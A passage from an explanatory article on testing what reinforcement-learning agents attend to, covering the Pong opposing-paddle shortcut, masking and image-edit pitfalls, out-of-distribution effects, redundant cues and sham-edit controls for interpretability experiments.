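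The hypothesis includes a claim that the agent avoids collisions, but this experiment measured only saliency. To test this claim, a researcher could place an enemy at different distances along the player's path, redraw all four frames, and record how often the agent turns away.

### The opposing paddle in Pong

In Pong, researchers did measure behaviour, and with more types of agent. The suspicion that Pong agents use the opposing paddle as a cue goes back at least to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), for which researchers wrote their own version of the game. One programmed opponent always followed the ball, as the Atari opponent does. Another followed the ball only when it was approaching, and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the first opponent seemed to learn a significantly better policy, often winning with 21 points after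 about 6,000 training iterations. The researchers suspected that these agents partly inferred the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. They considered such agents unsuitable for playing against people, who move less predictably.

That experiment changed the agents' training, so it doesn't directly show what a finished agent responds to. Delfosse and colleagues tested finished agents in their paper on concept bottlenecks. They had built agents that convert the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations between the objects, such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree that a person can read. In one Pong position, the tree based the action on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was at least partly ignoring the ball.

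They then tested ordinary neural agents, which learn from pixels and have no readable decision tree. The maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to play sensibly. They scored 16.4 on average in normal Pong, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. When the researchers made the opposing paddle invisible but let it keep playing, the neural agents fell to about the level of random play, as did the agents with decision trees.

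Hiding the paddle is a crude test because it is in effect an image edit, and it produces a picture that normal Pong never shows during a rally. An agent might fail because it has lost its cue to the ball's height or because the whole picture is unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues also trained a version of their readable agent with the opposing paddle deleted from its list of objects. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play when the paddle was invisible, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to play well. But this agent never receives the paddle's position, so hiding the paddle can't disturb it, and its success does little to explain why the others failed.

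Freezing the paddle is a better test. In the Lazy Enemy variant, both paddles stay visible, but the opponent freezes while the ball is on its way to the agent. Its height therefore stops being a guide to the ball's height exactly when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy Enemy |
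|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on normal Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO agent trained on Lazy Enemy | Not reported | 18.1 |
| People who practised normal Pong | −13.7 | −12.2 |

The variant is no harder to learn, since an agent trained on it scored 18.1. People played about equally poorly in both versions. The first agent's collapse therefore came from what it had learned in normal Pong.

Blüml and colleagues later repeated the test with six training algorithms. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN.

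| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The PPO agent here trained for 200 million frames, 20 times as many as the agent in the earlier paper, and did no better against the frozen paddle. More training on normal Pong apparently doesn't remove the habit, which makes sense because the cue works well in the normal game.

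IMPALA is a clear exception. Its score fell by only three points, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. So deep reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this habit in Pong. The paper's main text says IMPALA was the only one of these agents with a more complex network, which might explain the difference. But the appendix describes the PPO agents' network as IMPALA-style too, and if that is correct, the network can't be the whole explanation.

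The other agents didn't depend completely on the paddle, although the first HackAtari paper describes agents as incapable of catching the ball once the opponent is hidden or frozen. A score of −12.6 corresponds to losing about 21 to 8, while random play in the same variant loses about 21 to 1. These agents probably track both the ball and the paddle, or use the ball in some positions and the paddle in others.

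Scores alone can't show which. Lazy Enemy also affects the opponent's play, because the opponent starts each return from wherever it was frozen. A researcher could remove that complication by painting a frozen paddle onto every frame while the real opponent moves as usual. The agent's input would be the same as in Lazy Enemy until the agent returned the ball. A still more direct test would separate the two heights in a single position and record the agent's next move. Repeating this with the ball at different distances would show when each cue matters.

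Delfosse and colleagues think the Pong results cast doubt on whether the saliency maps are faithful to the network. That seems a little unfair, since the maps did highlight the opposing paddle and most of these agents did depend on it. The error was in how people explained the highlight. They assumed that an agent watching the opponent's paddle must be planning to hit the ball past it.

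## What an impossible frame does to a conclusion

When researchers hid the opposing paddle in Pong, the agents' collapse could have come from the lost cue or from the unfamiliar picture. Many image edits leave the same doubt, and the reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. The edit removes or changes a feature, such as the opposing paddle.
2. The edit also makes the input unlike anything the network received in training.
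3. Training did not fix the network's response to inputs of that kind.
4. If the output changes, the cause may therefore be the strangeness of the input and not the feature.

This argument does not apply to an edit that produces a frame the agent often meets, but it applies fully to a smeared or patched image that no state renders. Other cases fall in between, because training can fix a response more or less firmly. An agent that has met the Pong ball at almost every height will probably respond sensibly at one it has missed. A grey block is different because, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, an agent has no reason to treat a placeholder as "missing" unless its training was adapted to teach it that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explanation methods, classes a model's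 behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation.

The same doubt applies when the output doesn't change. Removing the paddle could make "up" less likely while the grey block makes it more likely, and the two effects could cancel out.

A mask can even introduce features that a model treats as evidence for a different label. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and an image classifier called ResNet-50 labelled the result a crossword puzzle. The label is reasonable for a grid of black squares, but it reveals very little about how the classifier recognises flatworms.

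### Explanations that depend on the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal examined this problem in networks that classify text. An input is "out-of-distribution" if it doesn't come from the distribution of the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues had already observed that when a model does worse on edited inputs, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

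Hase and colleagues don't think this complaint is quite right for a single trained model. Replacing the features changed the prediction, so the cause is clear. For the edited input to have been familiar, the model would have needed different training data, which would have made it a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to tell them how training taught a model to use a feature as evidence. An explanation that depends instead on the model's random starting weights, or on technical settings, gives them a different kind of information. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from earlier work.

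Their example is a language model trained further to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a placeholder token and records the change in the output. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's response to it depends largely on factors other than that training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models trained from different random seeds both give "wonderful" a 0.95 chance of being positive, but one gives the placeholder 0.50 and the other gives it 0.80. The word's importance is then 0.45 in one model and 0.15 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. Similarly, two Pong agents could play identically but respond differently to a grey block.

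Counterfactual Training, a proposed remedy, trains the model on edited inputs as well. Each training batch includes a copy of every text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random, and has the same label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On test texts with random words removed, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models with standard training.

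The explanations changed too. One common score measures how far a model's confidence falls when a researcher removes the words an explanation ranks highest. On the dataset BoolQ, explanations found by random search scored 55.8 points for standard models and 31.6 for the new ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to find edits that push a model's confidence to an extreme. But the new models were also trained to answer from a few words, so they would lose less confidence anyway. The 24-point difference probably reflects both effects.

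Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not entirely remove the influence of the random seed. It also can't explain an agent that is already trained, because it produces a new one. With Atari agents, the method could also create the habit that the researcher wanted to test for. For example, a Pong agent trained with patches that sometimes hide the ball would have a good reason to start using the opposing paddle.

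Realistic replacements don't necessarily solve the problem either. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text, and averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This may be because a plausible word has its own meaning and can suggest the wrong answer. In-painted images have the same weakness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a generative model used for realistic edits needs its own validation.

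### How large the mask effect can be

Jain and colleagues masked parts of many photographs and measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important regions first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible and had shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Like most Atari agents, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, but it is much larger and has a different task.

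The effect was much smaller in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and can process any subset of them. The researchers left out the patches they wanted to remove, so they didn't need a fill colour. Training ResNet-50 with half of the patches randomly blacked out also reduced the effect.

Masking exactly the right region doesn't remove the problem. *NICE* (2026) studies networks that process graphs (sets of linked items) in cases where the researchers know which parts of the graph determine the correct answer. Even masks based on this knowledge shifted the networks' internal representations clearly away from normal.

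Two recent methods try to correct the outputs afterwards. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when a mask covers irrelevant areas. Without changing the classifier, they fit a simple linear correction to its outputs so that its answers for masked images match its answers for the originals. This consistently reduced the bias from masking and sometimes worked better than retraining. They conclude that the bias is often superficial rather than a deep fault in what the network has learned.

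Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct a classifier's confidence instead. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.80. They found that masking and blurring make calibration worse. Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number that depends on how much of the image the mask covers. For ResNet-50 with black masks, it cut the largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. Standard calibration, fitted only to unmasked images, raised the largest error for a vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.306.

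Neither method transfers easily to a game-playing agent. When a mask hides the ball, the agent's action should change, and a correction that makes the masked and unmasked outputs match would remove part of this real effect. ReCalX needs a correct answer for each masked image, and Atari frames don't come with one. It also doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so if a mask changes the agent's top-ranked action, ReCalX can't restore the original.

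### A grey patch over the opposing paddle

In this invented example, a Pong agent has a 0.80 chance of choosing "up" in a certain position. A researcher makes three edits, each in all four frames of the stack, and records the chance again.

| Input | Chance of "up" |
|---|---|
| Original frames | 0.80 |
| Grey patch over the opposing paddle | 0.50 |
| Same patch over empty background | 0.55 |
| Opposing paddle removed in the simulator state | 0.78 |

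Covering the opposing paddle cut the chance of "up" by 0.30, but the same patch cut it by 0.25 where there was nothing to cover. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from the patch, and the 0.05 difference between the two patched versions is the part attributable to the paddle. With only the first two results, the researcher might conclude that the agent relies heavily on the paddle.

Removing the paddle from the simulator state lowered the chance by only 0.02. This suggests that the paddle's presence makes little difference to the agent in this position. It doesn't settle whether the agent tracks the paddle's height, because the agent might follow the paddle when there is one and rely on the ball when there isn't. To find out, the researcher has to move the paddle while keeping it on the screen.

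The two estimates of the paddle's effect, 0.05 and 0.02, differ because subtracting the patch effect is only approximate. If removing the paddle accounts for 0.02 of the 0.30, the patch must account for the other 0.28, not the 0.25 measured elsewhere. There are several possible reasons:

- The network may respond differently to a grey block in different parts of the screen. At the left edge, for instance, a block might resemble a paddle.
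- The effects of the patch and the missing paddle may not add up. A network might ignore the paddle as long as the rest of the picture looks normal, and depend on it when a patch disrupts the other cues.
- Probabilities don't change evenly. The patch over empty background cut the odds of "up" from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. If the agent had started with a 0.98 chance of "up", the same proportional cut in the odds would have left it at 0.94, a fall of only 0.04.

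The researcher also can't measure the effect of a small patch and scale it up for a larger one. Decker and colleagues found that calibration errors varied widely with the amount masked and didn't always grow with it. ResNet-50's errors were largest when the mask covered relatively little of the image.

### When either cue is enough

A grey patch can make an unimportant object look important. Redundant cues can make an important object look unimportant, even when every edited frame is ordinary.

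*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) gives a minimal example. A classifier receives three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs max(x₁, x₂, x₃). If all three are 1, setting any one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) had earlier described this as the saturation problem and showed that it also affects gradient maps.

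Methods that search for the smallest sufficient part of an image have a related weakness. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested one such method on an image with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output, and the method usually credited only one patch. VisionMask also favours small areas, so it might do the same.

Beechey and colleagues work through a similar case with a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign shows that the destination is 10 miles away, to the right. One of their imaginary agents turns right if it has either the direction or the distance, and otherwise chooses at random. The table compares it with another, for which each cue adds the same amount.

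| What the agent knows | Chance of turning right if either cue is enough | Chance of turning right if each cue adds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Distance only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one cue at a time would suggest that the first agent uses neither. Beechey and colleagues instead calculate Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the agent could receive the features. For the first agent, whichever cue comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. The second agent's cues also get 0.25 each, so Shapley values show that both cues contribute but don't distinguish the two agents. It's therefore better to report all four probabilities.

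State edits do not prevent this error. Suppose a Pong agent moves up if either the ball or the opposing paddle is above its own paddle. If both are above it, the researcher can lower either one below it, in the image or in the simulator, and the agent will still move up. If both start below it, raising either one above it makes the agent move up. The agent tracks both objects, but a researcher who tested only the first position would conclude that it tracks neither.

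The researcher therefore has to try all four combinations of high and low positions of the ball and the opponent, as Déletang and colleagues did with the floors and pills in their maze. Moving the objects is better than removing them, because a rally with neither a ball nor an opponent is much stranger than one with them at different heights.

### Objections

One objection is that a network's response to any input, however strange, is a fact about the network. Hase and colleagues accept this for a single trained model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also defend tests on "impossible data points" when the aim is to explain a particular model. They compared two ways of handling correlated features: changing one while leaving the others alone, and letting the others change as they usually would.

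Letting the other features change along with the one being tested can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index appeared important because it is correlated with the model's inputs, although it wasn't one of them. In Pong, the same approach would give the opposing paddle credit even if the agent responded only to the ball. Chen and colleagues also used both approaches to rank the features behind a bank's predictions of loan default. Applicants could lower their predicted risk much more by changing the features ranked highest by the approach that breaks the correlations than by changing those ranked highest by the other.

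The objection is right that researchers need to break correlations. But both of those models were linear. A linear model gives a feature the same weight on every input, so its response to an impossible combination of features shows how it treats possible ones. A deep network can process strange inputs differently from ordinary ones, so its response to an impossible combination may not show this.

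Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network in which an edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding up the activity of three units, and a total above zero means A. Natural A inputs activate the first unit or the second, never the third. The researchers edited the network's internal activity on two B inputs by adding the average difference between A and B. The network then classified both inputs as A, but for one of them the whole total came from the third unit.

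Generalizing from an agent's response to a grey block to its behavior in ordinary play requires further evidence. But for someone worried about attackers or a dirty camera lens, the response to strange inputs may be what matters. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that whether an unnatural edit is a problem depends on the claim it is meant to support.

Another objection, which is correct, is that state edits can be just as unfamiliar to an agent as image edits. The Amidar agent that Witty and colleagues tested failed after small changes to the board, and its internal activity on the changed boards was far from anything in training. In the invented example, removing the paddle from the state could have lowered the chance of "up" to 0.50 instead of 0.78. The missing paddle and the unfamiliar screen would then have explained the drop equally well.

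A state edit has the narrower advantage of ruling out smears, grey blocks and half-transparent objects as causes of the agent's response, because the renderer never draws them. The researcher can also change the state gradually, for instance by moving the paddle 2 pixels, then 4, then 8. A response that develops steadily from familiar positions is easier to trust than one that appears only at the most extreme position. Witty and colleagues recommend basing the type and size of an edit on how conditions are likely to vary where the agent will be used.

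A third objection is that tests in familiar situations can't answer some questions. If two cues, or two candidate goals, coincided throughout training, any situation that separates them is new to the agent. A rule against unfamiliar tests would make it impossible to tell them apart.

Researchers can distinguish confusion from the hypothesis by choosing tests in which the two predict different behaviour. Almost any kind of confusion could make an Amidar agent stand still after an edit, but confusion is a poor explanation when the maze agent turns to the side indicated by the floor nearly every time. In Pong, a researcher could keep the ball still and put the opposing paddle at ten different heights, all common in ordinary play. If the agent's paddle moved towards the matching height every time, the agent would almost certainly be tracking the opposing paddle.

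An agent's features may not match the simulator's variables. Pong stores the heights of the ball and the paddles, but the network may respond to the difference between two of these heights, or to the number of bright pixels in part of the screen. Similarly, a Breakout agent may respond to a tunnel through the bricks, although the simulator has no variable for one.

A researcher can test what an agent tracks without knowing how the network represents the feature, because tracking is a matter of behaviour. But the choice of variables limits which explanations the researcher will consider. Moving the ball and the agent's paddle together keeps the gap between them the same, which helps to separate the agent's response to the gap from its response to the ball's height. An image edit may be a more direct test for a feature such as brightness.

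Researchers can also find and edit the network's own features, but they then face the same difficulty inside the network. Grant and colleagues examined three common methods for doing this, and all three produced internal activity outside the natural range. They advise reporting how far an edit moves the activity from normal and repeating the edit in different contexts.

### Checks that strengthen an image edit

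A sham edit, such as the grey patch over empty background, changes the picture as much as the real edit does but leaves the feature alone. It should match the real edit in size, shape, colour and number of frames. The researcher needs more than one sham because the effect may depend on where the patch is. Suppose the researcher puts the patch in 40 empty places and the chance of "up" falls by at least 0.30 in 12 of them. A fall of 0.30 when the patch covers the paddle would then not be unusual.

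This check matters because masking random regions can change a model's prediction about as often as masking the regions an explanation ranks highest, as Jain and colleagues found with ResNet-50. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a similar comparison with random removal to estimate how much unfamiliar inputs affect the results.

The sham edit has to suit the real one. Painting background over background changes nothing, so a researcher who erases objects by painting over them needs a sham that erases an irrelevant object of similar size. It can be hard to know which objects are irrelevant, as the score display in Amidar showed. A researcher with a generative editor can use it to redraw the region without changing its contents, which measures the effect of the editor's flaws.

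A second check is to make the same change in the simulator and compare the rendered frame with the edited image pixel by pixel. If they match in every frame, the agent must respond identically to both, so no patch effect remains. If they don't match, the researcher can give both versions to the agent and measure how much its action probabilities differ. Even in a study that mostly uses image edits, comparing a few hundred frames this way gives an idea of how far to trust the rest. For a robot, a photograph of the physically altered scene can replace the rendered frame.

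The edit should also cover the agent's whole history, which may be a stack of four frames or, if the agent has a recurrent memory, the whole episode so far. The sham edit should cover the same frames, or the comparison will mix the effect of the patch with the effect of its sudden appearance.

The last check is to try the method on an agent with a known flaw, like the Space Invaders agent that never received its own ship's position. For the grey-patch test, a researcher could train one Pong agent with the opposing paddle erased from every frame and another with the ball erased, so that the second has to rely on the paddle. If a patch over the paddle lowers the chance of "up" by 0.30 in the first agent too, the method is measuring a response to the patch itself. If the patch has no effect on the second agent, the method is missing a cue that the agent needs. Both agents should have the same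 type of network and otherwise the same training as the agent under study, because networks can differ greatly in how they respond to masks.
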